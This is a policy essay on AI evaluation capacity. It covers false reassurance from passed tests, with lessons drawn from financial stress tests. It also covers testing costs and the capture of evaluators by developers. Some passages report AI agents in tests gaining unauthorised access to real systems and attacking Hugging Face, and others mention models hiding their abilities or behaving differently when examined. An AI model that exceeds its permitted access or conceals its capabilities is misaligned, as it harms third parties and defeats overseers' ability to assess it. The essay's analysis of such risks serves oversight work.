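80 / (80 + 760) = 9.5%

Passing the test roughly halves the chance that a model is dangerous, which is useful but far from proof that the model is safe. An official who believes that the test catches 95% of dangerous models would expect only 10 of them to pass. The official would then put the chance that a passing model is dangerous at 10 / 770, or 1.3%, which is about a seventh of the true figure.

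Whether this mistake does any harm depends on the decision. With the earlier losses of 100 for releasing a dangerous model and 5 for delaying any model, a government should release a model only if the chance of danger is below 5%, so without a test it would delay every model and lose 5. Someone who read the pass correctly would also delay, since the chance of danger is still 9.5%. The overconfident official releases every model that passes. The average loss is then 8.8, with 8 from dangerous models and 0.8 from delaying the models that failed, which is worse than the loss of 5 with no test.

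If a delay instead causes a loss of 15, the cautious reader and the overconfident one both release the models that pass. The average loss is 10.4, compared with 15 without a test. The overconfident reader is just as wrong about the danger as before, but the mistake doesn't change the decision. False reassurance does most harm when the true risk is a little too high to accept and people believe it is a little lower and therefore acceptable.

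A jump in ability makes the error larger. Suppose the old test gives no information about the next model, and that model is no more likely to be dangerous than the old one was before its test. The probability that it is dangerous is then back to 20%, and an official who still assumes 1.3% is too low by a factor of 15. A much more capable model would probably be more dangerous than that. In a slow takeoff, the next model resembles the last one, so an old result keeps some of its value.

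A second test helps only if it can catch dangers that the first one missed. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, passing the second lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 9.5% to about 4.2%. If they miss exactly the same dangerous models, the chance stays at 9.5% however many times evaluators repeat them.

The hardest number to find is the share of dangerous models a test catches, because nobody has a list of the ones it missed. Researchers can estimate it by training models with a hidden dangerous ability and counting how many an independent team discovers. The estimate would probably be too high for models that hide their abilities better than the researchers can hide them.

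### Twenty-four passes in a row

Official tests have reassured people about failing institutions before. By mid-2008, two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. A 1992 law had created a regulator, OFHEO, and required it to test whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of severe conditions. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) describes what happened.

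OFHEO took almost a decade to design the test. It used records of past mortgages to predict how many borrowers would default if interest rates moved sharply and house prices followed the path they had taken in one hard-hit region from 1984 to 1993. When the test came into force in 2002, prominent economists including Joseph Stiglitz concluded that a company that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

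Both companies passed in all 24 quarters up to June 2008, usually with a lot of capital to spare. When OFHEO later made Fannie Mae correct its accounts, its surplus for 2003 almost disappeared. In September 2008, the government found both companies insolvent and took control of them. The rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

The passes came from one model, which OFHEO had estimated from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated, even though lending practices changed. By the end of 2007, about 2% of the companies' standard 30-year loans were defaulting within two years, while the model predicted about 0.5%. Frame and colleagues found that updating the model every quarter would have halved its errors after 2006. With extra data, such as borrowers' credit scores, the updated model would have shown a shortage of capital a year before the rescue.

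OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. It assumed house prices would fall by 11%, but they fell by almost 18%. It also had prices rising for the first two and a half years, when new loans are increasingly likely to default. Frame and colleagues are fairly forgiving about the size of the assumed fall, because requiring enough capital for every conceivable crisis might do more harm than good.

The test also covered only the loans the companies already had. More than half of their loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so even an accurate test in 2005 would have missed most of the danger. An evaluation of today's AI model has the same limitation if the danger comes from the model that its developer trains next. OFHEO left out future loans because it would have had to guess how many there would be and how risky they would be. Evaluators who try to allow for the next AI model have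 to make similar guesses.

The test clearly failed, but how much recklessness it caused is less clear. A separate legal minimum already required more capital than the stress test did, so abolishing the test would not have let the companies hold less. Many investors expected the government to rescue the companies and might have lent to them anyway. Frame and colleagues, however, think the test weakened the companies' incentive to manage risk, because OFHEO had published every equation and the companies could take on risks that the test didn't capture. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

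Publishing everything also made the test hard to change, because each revision had to go through public rule-making. AI evaluators can avoid part of this problem by publishing their methods and error rates while keeping the test tasks secret.

### Europe's banks in July 2010

During the debt crisis of 2010, the European Union stress-tested 91 banks that held about 65% of its banking assets. CEBS, a committee of national supervisors, coordinated the exercise. Its *Press release on the results of the 2010 EU-wide stress testing exercise* (2010) describes a scenario that combined a bad economy with a shock to government debt and lasted until the end of 2011. CEBS set a pass mark of 6% for each bank's Tier 1 ratio, a standard measure of how well its capital can absorb losses.

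The banks would have lost €566 billion in this scenario, but their combined ratio would have fallen only from 10.3% to 9.2%. Seven banks failed, and Morningstar's *Europe's banks sail through stress test* put the capital they needed at just €3.5 billion. Government support accounted for 1.2 percentage points of the combined ratio.

Dow Jones Newswires listed Bank of Ireland, Allied Irish and the Belgian bank Dexia among those that passed. By the end of November, Ireland had needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks, and in December its government took control of Allied Irish. Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue and break up Dexia in October 2011.

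Interest.co.nz reported at the time that CEBS said it had not directly tested liquidity risk, the danger that a bank runs out of cash because nobody will lend to it. Such funding problems were a large part of the trouble at Dexia and the Irish banks. Morningstar also noted that the scenario did not include a default by any European government, which was what investors feared most.

Analysts who thought the scenario too mild could work out the effect of a worse one, because CEBS published each bank's holdings of government debt. Officials were less careful. According to Cayman Compass' *Seven EU banks fail stress test*, Spain's central bank said the exercise confirmed that the Spanish banking system was sound. Two years later Spain asked the eurozone for money to rescue its banks. It is hard to know whether Spain would have acted sooner without the test, but the result gave officials an argument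 that their existing plans were enough.

### A test that helped after the shock

The American bank tests of 2009 went much better. In February, with the financial crisis well under way, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner announced a stress test of the 19 largest US banking groups. Frame and colleagues report that the test was widely seen as credible and reduced uncertainty about which banks were strong.

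This success depended on money. A bank that turned out to need more capital and couldn't raise it privately could apply to the Treasury. Supervisors could publish a bad result because the bank had a way to survive it. In Europe the following year, CEBS left the failing banks to their national authorities.

AI evaluators may face a similar problem. If a failed test would ruin a developer or provoke a sudden ban, everyone involved will be under pressure to find that the model passed. An agreed response that a developer could survive, such as a fixed-length pause to repair the model, would make an honest result easier to publish.

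The 2009 tests also support building evaluation capacity before a crisis. American supervisors could do the work within months because they already had trained staff and the legal power to examine banks' books. The comparison fits an AI takeoff of months reasonably well, but it offers little guidance for one lasting days. It is also limited because AI systems, unlike bank loans, may behave differently when examined.

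### How developers report their results

For several years, developers' main safety argument was that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cites Lawrence Chan of METR, who explained that companies implicitly relied on low test scores to justify their releases.

Rising scores have weakened that argument. For example, Lab-Bench, a biology test, came out in July 2024. By September an OpenAI model was scoring 75% at correcting mistakes in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. Such a score gives little reassurance that a model is safe, though it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

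Developers now also argue that their safeguards would stop anyone from misusing a capable model. This argument also relies on a negative result, namely that testers tried and failed to get past the safeguards. Fable 5 did well in such a test shortly before Amazon found a gap in its safeguards.

Readers of a developer's report need to know which result would have led the company to call its model dangerous. Otherwise, the company can explain away any score after seeing it. They also need to know what the scores mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives the example of reports that claim a model scored "above human average" without clearly defining how expert those humans were. The claim could mean that the model beat the average student or the average virologist, which would be very different findings.

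Better reporting could create false confidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers published test results into a common format, warns that developers may treat complete documentation as evidence of good testing. A company could fill in every box about a test that was much too easy, so officials shouldn't treat a complete form as a passing result. Reporting standards are still worth having, because a reader can spot an easy test only if the company describes it.

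### Do decision-makers read the caveats?

AISI and METR both publish the limits of their work, as good evaluators should. This prevents false reassurance only if decision-makers take those limits into account.

There is little direct evidence about how ministers and executives read evaluation reports, and the cases point in different directions. Investment analysts, who had a reason to look for problems, noticed the gaps in the European bank tests, while Spain's central bank, which had a banking system to defend, emphasised the good news. In 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to expert testers' misgivings. In the Fable 5 dispute, the US government may have done the opposite and overruled a favourable result from its own testers. Officials can probably ignore reassurance as well as caveats when other pressures are strong enough.

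Making the caveats part of the result would be safer. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that evaluators publish a restricted claim instead of a score. An evaluator might report that a model failed to complete an attack within a certain budget, in a setting that the model could probably recognise as a test. An official who quoted that sentence would have to quote the limits too.

Barnett and Thiergart go further in *Declare and Justify*. They want regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety claims, defend them in a review by outside experts, and halt development if the defence is inadequate. But they believe that nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions about AI systems acting by themselves. Applied strictly, their rule could stop most work on the most capable models. People who want that should argue for it openly, not through a disclosure rule.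 Requiring developers to publish their assumptions, without the automatic halt, would be much easier to adopt and would still give critics something specific to challenge.

Passes could also expire. For example, a pass might lapse once the developer has a model whose time horizon is 50% longer than the tested model's. At the current pace this would happen after about two months, which is enough time to run another test. If time horizons doubled every two weeks, a pass would last about eight days, and if they doubled every twelve hours, it would last about seven hours. Developers would spend most of a fast takeoff without a valid pass, so they would probably resist the rule unless governments had agreed beforehand on what a developer may still do while it waits for the next test.

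## Diverted resources and other costs

If a model's pass expired every few weeks, evaluators would have to keep retesting it, which would take time from other work. Evaluation capacity could be useful, and even repay its budget, and still be a mistake if the same people, money, computing power and political attention would have achieved more elsewhere. An experienced researcher's best alternative might be alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, or security work that stops attackers from stealing a model.

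The objection that evaluation diverts resources is weak when applied to money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million, so the $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI would pay for about one training run. Senior researchers are much harder to replace, because few people can work out whether a model is hiding its abilities, and most of them would also be valuable to an alignment team.

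### Who works on what

A rough count from September 2025, based mainly on organisations' websites, found about 600 people doing technical AI safety research and 500 doing policy and other non-technical safety work. The three groups classed as evaluators, AISI, METR and Apollo Research, had about 100 of the technical staff between them, or 16%.

The count put each organisation in a single category and missed many Chinese groups, as well as people who do safety research without calling it that. It also listed only 50 technical staff at AISI, while AISI reported over 100 that December. Correcting that figure raises the evaluators' share to about 22%. Developers' own safety teams are even harder to count. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

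The share of safety funding that goes to evaluation is also unclear. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted the 2024 grants of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, mostly by title, and found that 68% of $28 million in technical grants, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. But the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field. If the $19 million was all that went to evaluation, the share was only 11%.

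Funding has grown substantially since then. The estimates for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, up from roughly $570 million for 2025. Many of these estimates are guesses, some of the money is counted twice, and the bulletin doesn't list how much goes to evaluation. Still, Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, is alone nearly twice IFP's proposed annual budget for CAISI.

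With this much money available, a grant to evaluators probably takes little away from alignment research. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In an earlier discussion, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said the funder had too few grantmakers and had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

Hiring evaluation staff could draw people away from alignment research. The 184 staff in IFP's plan would equal about 30% of the technical researchers in the 2025 count. But CAISI wouldn't recruit them all from safety groups, and hiring from security firms or teams that make models more capable wouldn't take anyone from alignment research. Junior staff are also fairly plentiful, since by one estimate more than 2,000 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. Alignment research would lose the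 most if CAISI hired from the few dozen people who could lead either a testing team or an alignment team.

### Why thorough testing costs so much

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, perform better when more money is spent running them. Cottier (2025) estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that testing such models thoroughly might cost millions of dollars a year. The price of any given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, so an expensive test shows what many people will soon be able to do cheaply.

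Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the cost of completing a whole benchmark falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Their estimate is probably a better guide than Cottier's range, which tracks the price of each token, because newer models use more tokens. It also draws on many more models. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year.

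Evaluators mostly need to test the newest models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. AISI's *More compute, more capability* helps to explain why. The number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time the task would take a person, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. At the current pace, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, so the longest tasks a model can manage would need roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens each year.

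Evaluators could cap the number of tokens, but the results would be misleading. When AISI raised its cap on hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, its estimate of the best models' time horizon at 80% success rose from about 2 hours to 14.

Reliable results also require repeated runs because agents are inconsistent. In one test, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed consistently across eight. One set of tests, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000 to run once, so running it eight times would cost about $320,000. A single benchmark is much cheaper, but the price depends heavily on the model. *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific work on natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $43 on the cheapest model.

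Building a test can cost more than running it. Timing people on 30 month-long tasks would take 20,000 hours and cost $3 million at $150 an hour. For a harder hacking test, the evaluation company EquiStamp wanted unpublished software flaws. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

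Evaluators can shrink a test made of simple questions by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but the best methods shrink agent tests only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts whether an agent will succeed and stops the run once the answer seems clear. Stopping early is reasonable for comparing products but riskier in a search for dangerous abilities, because agents solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. Sharing detailed results seems a more promising way to save money, since companies, academics and auditors often pay for nearly the same test.

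If thorough testing cost $2 million in 2025 and that cost tripled every year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, it would reach $18 million in 2027, about three times what IFP's plan allows for computing. Cost is a minor objection now, but it may become a larger one. More funding also can't guarantee enough access to models. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and often share one connection that limits how much they can use it.

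### When to move a researcher

A researcher should move to evaluation only if the expected gain exceeds what they would achieve elsewhere:

p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + p₃E₃ > p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + p₃A₃

Here *p* is the probability of each takeoff speed, *E* is the gain from one more evaluator at that speed, and *A* is the gain from the same person's best alternative. The numbers below are invented, but the evaluation values keep the proportions of the earlier model.

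| Takeoff | Evaluation | Security | Long-term alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Middling | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fast | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

With the earlier probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, an extra evaluator is worth 3.2, compared with 2.5 for security and 2.6 for alignment, so the researcher should move to evaluation.

If someone instead gives fast takeoff an 80% chance and splits the rest between slow and middling in the same proportion as before, the evaluator is worth only 1.55, so the researcher should work on security. Security becomes the better choice once the chance of a fast takeoff passes about 45%.

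Expecting a fast takeoff isn't a reason to prefer every alternative to evaluation, though. Long-term alignment research also takes time to produce benefits, and at 80% it is worth 1.4, slightly less than evaluation. People who expect a fast takeoff should favour work whose benefits will be in place when the takeoff begins, such as better security, monitoring that is already running or a tested way to shut systems down.

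The rule applies to the next person hired, and the 180th evaluator presumably adds less than the 10th. So someone could consistently support a small, excellent government testing team and oppose expanding it to 184 people. The rule also treats money separately from people, because if takeoff starts soon, a new grant has little time to produce trained staff, while an experienced researcher can change jobs next month.

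It also assumes, too pessimistically, that evaluation does nothing for alignment. Alignment researchers need tests to find out whether their methods work. METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and their findings were as useful to people who build monitoring as to people who assess it. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, studies how to control untrustworthy AI and also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. IFP wants CAISI to be able to pay for computing power for developers' alignment teams.

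In the 80% case, evaluation falls short of security by 0.95. To close the gap, an evaluator's work would have to contribute 38% as much to other safety work as the same person could contribute to security full time. That is plausible for someone who tests monitoring systems, but much less plausible for someone who maintains a hacking benchmark.

### Help to developers

Developers use tests as targets, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes this as one purpose of testing. Its suggested life cycle begins with tasks that agents complete less than 10% of the time, partly "to drive hill-climbing", or making repeated small changes that raise a score. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it.

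Elicitation can also help developers, because evaluators who find a better way to run a model make it more useful as well as easier to assess. When AISI publishes how much agents improve with extra computing power, anyone who sells agents can use the result.

Proponents reply that public testing probably adds little to the speed of AI progress, because developers have far more money than evaluators and build their own tests. Nobody has measured the effect. If public testing sped up progress by 1%, the seven months of warning in the earlier example would shrink by about two days, a small loss given that testing provides the warning. The tradeoff is worse for someone who expects a fast takeoff and therefore little warning.

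Evaluators can also choose work that helps developers less. Testing safeguards helps a company find weaknesses to fix without making the model more capable. When testing for dangerous abilities, evaluators can keep the tasks secret. The tests that help developers most are public and difficult, and they measure generally useful skills such as programming. A government institute has the least reason to build those, since companies will pay for them anyway.

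### Testing in place of limits

Political attention may be the scarcest of the four resources, so a law that only funds testing could crowd out one that sets limits. A minister can also answer calls for limits by pointing to the tests. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations are valuable but warn against relying on them as the main way to make AI safe.

The proposed guidelines for the "day after" explosive growth illustrate the worry, because IFP does not recommend that the government or developers commit to carrying them out. It sees the planning itself as the main benefit. Someone who thinks binding limits are already overdue could fairly see this as a way to look prepared without giving anything up.

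But measurable thresholds could also make limits easier to agree on. IFP points out that some people disagree about limits because they predict different rates of progress. A sceptic who doubts that AI will ever reach a threshold gives up little by agreeing to a limit that takes effect only at that threshold.

A testing law could do net harm if it made binding limits on AI less likely. If such limits would do ten times as much good as the law, the law is worth passing unless it lowers their chance by more than 10 percentage points. That seems a large effect for one modest law. The threshold is much lower in a fast takeoff, because only limits already in force would count. If the law were worth a fifth as much in that case, it would do net harm if it lowered the chance of limits by more than 2 points.

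Writing the limit into the testing law as an if-then rule would avoid this trade-off. If that version can't pass now, supporters of limits have to judge whether it could get the votes later. They should be more willing to accept testing alone if they think it never will.

### Accidents during tests

Tests can harm people who are not involved in them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, supplied by an outside company, was connected.

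Evaluators now carry out so many runs that accidents will happen even at a rate as low as one run in 23,500. The victims may not notice. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

AISI had its own accident between 25 and 28 July, when OpenAI's was already public. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had deliberately given agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what an attacker might achieve. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

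AISI's rate of 8% is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's. The two sets of tests were too different to compare strictly, but open internet access was clearly a large risk, and AISI chose to take it. AISI has since changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

Defenders of testing can say that better isolation would have prevented most of these accidents, and that it is useful to learn how agents behave before millions of people use them. Stopping outside tests wouldn't remove the danger either. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or a company's internal tests. These are good replies, but they don't fully excuse the accidents, because the testers had removed safeguards that customers' versions have.

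Isolation also costs money. When EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, mentioned the cost of buying unpublished flaws, one developer suggested letting its model look for new ones on the open internet. That would save up to $100,000 per flaw but risk another accident. More capable models will also find more ways out of a closed environment, so the cost of isolation would probably grow fastest in a fast takeoff.

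An accident can take testing capacity away just when people need it. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. A week later it was still holding back the ones that could reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). At the end of August it was still analysing what had gone wrong, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An institute that expects to work during a takeoff should keep a second, fully isolated test environment, so that it can shut one down and keep testing in the other.

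## Capture by developers

An evaluator can gradually come to serve the companies it tests, which economists and lawyers call capture. Unlike accidents during tests, which are easy to see, capture may go unnoticed until people need an honest answer from the evaluator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture as the process through which special interests affect any form of state intervention. That is too broad for evaluation, because it would count a developer's correction of a factual error in a report as capture. A better test is whether the evaluator would have reached and published the same finding if the developer had wanted the opposite one.

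By this test, an evaluator can cooperate with a developer without being captured. METR relied on OpenAI's records, staff and computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack and still reported that far more agents had taken part than people had thought.

An evaluator can lack skill without being captured. An unskilled evaluator tends to make mistakes both for and against the developer, while a captured one makes mistakes that favor the developer. This is only a rough guide. OFHEO, the American mortgage regulator, made mistakes that favored the companies it tested, but an out-of-date model caused some of those mistakes.

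Capture can happen without bribes or lies. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments oversee competing private regulators, lists subtler causes, such as shared professional networks and regulators' dependence on industry for information.

### Voluntary access

Developers may deny further access to evaluators who displease them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and how, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

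Developers can capture government bodies too. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but aren't independent of industry influence, because CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. These ties show a risk of capture, but not that it has happened.

OpenAI's new programme shows how much a developer can control outside evaluators' access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside it. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be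 allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but the pilots are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one lasting six weeks. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be agreeable during the pilot.

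### Payment by the tested company

If a company chooses and pays its evaluator, a lenient evaluator may win more business. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

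METR avoids most of this problem. It says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, which was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone. A developer could make METR's work much harder by ending this free use, even if METR could still pay for access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, Anthropic's partner, may meet that standard because it has many other clients, but its billion-dollar commitment to the partnership gives it a strong commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

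Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is a harder case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks its arrangement with OpenAI looks like contract work, because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is awkward to write a frank report about a company that might make another offer.

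### Shared staff and friends

Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. Staff have moved in both directions, for example from OpenAI to AISI and from the American institute to Anthropic. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for developers, because safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how companies train their models.

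An AI evaluator who may want a job at a developer next year has a reason not to upset that company. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of this changing an evaluator's finding, but such a case would be very hard to detect.

Friendships with developers' staff can also bias evaluators. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps, but readers still don't know how much to discount the findings.

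People with similar backgrounds may also make the same mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning about an ideological "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share views about which risks matter. Both could then overlook the same danger, even if neither is trying to please the other.

### Control over what evaluators publish

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

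Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot. This right makes it hard for OpenAI to hide that something is missing, but readers may still not know whether the missing part would have changed their minds.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is more encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, and explained the differences so that readers can see how the company responded to criticism. A captured evaluator would more likely have settled the disagreement privately and published only the milder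 review.

### Influence over tests and thresholds

A developer can influence which questions an evaluator asks, even if the evaluator is free to answer them honestly. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that definitions like this put developers' priorities ahead of more common harms.

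A high threshold has some merit, since a low one could lead to constant intervention. The word "imminent" is more worrying, because evaluators can often show that a model can do something dangerous but can rarely show that anyone is about to use it that way.

*Law Proofing the Future* warns that technology companies often present their own habits as "best practices", knowing that poorer competitors will struggle to follow them. Sometimes the advice is still good, as when OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations asks evaluators to state which claim a test was meant to support. Any careful evaluator would agree.

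Developers can also exploit a test's rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that published only that score would mislead people even if every score were measured honestly.

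### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to prevent capture comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

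Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
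- Engineering colleges took 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than very low readings. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the new system reduced that error by 50% to 70%.

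In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These same firms reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

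### How far the lesson carries

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, rechecking readings would help little if plants could still reward lenient auditors by hiring them again. The researchers also caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

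The effect would probably be smaller in AI, because evaluators have less room for improvement. Gujarat's auditors competed on price in a market where everyone expected unreliable reports, whereas the AI evaluator METR takes no fee and has publicly criticised the companies it works with. Still, technical qualifications and the threat of losing a licence weren't enough to keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the audited company chose and paid them, and that lesson does seem to apply to AI.

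Random assignment would also achieve less in AI than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. If there were five developers and four qualified evaluators, every evaluator would soon have worked with every developer, and their staff would still know one another.

AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than pollution audits. A second team can measure the same chimney's emissions ten days later, and it could rerun a hacking test if the developer kept the same version of the model available. But many of the most important findings are judgements, such as whether the risk from a model is very low, and two honest teams may disagree about those.

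The biggest difference is that the Gujarat regulator could fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity after a bad report, so accurate reports gave plants a reason to clean up. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. Under a voluntary arrangement, reporting might become more honest without making developers any safer.

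### Why capture threatens an early investment

Capture is a particular concern for an institution that a government builds early and keeps for an emergency. Its evaluators deal with developers every week but get only occasional public attention. They may accept a redaction one month and drop an awkward question the next, and without a crisis, the harm from these concessions can go unnoticed.

An evaluator's lack of seriously critical reports is weak evidence that developers have captured it. If one model in 20 deserves such a report, even a completely honest evaluator would have a 36% chance of writing none in 20 evaluations, and its record would then look the same as a captured evaluator's.

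The earlier model of three takeoff speeds can include this risk. Averaged over the three speeds, capacity built now is worth 70 and capacity begun late is worth 38, and building now costs 5 more. Suppose developers have captured the institution by the time takeoff begins with probability *c*, and that a captured institution is worth −30 because officials trust its reassurances. Building now is better only if

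70 × (1 − c) − 30 × c > 38 + 5

which means *c* must be below 27%. A 10% chance of capture each year would use up that margin in about three years. If a captured institution is merely useless, *c* can be as high as 39%.

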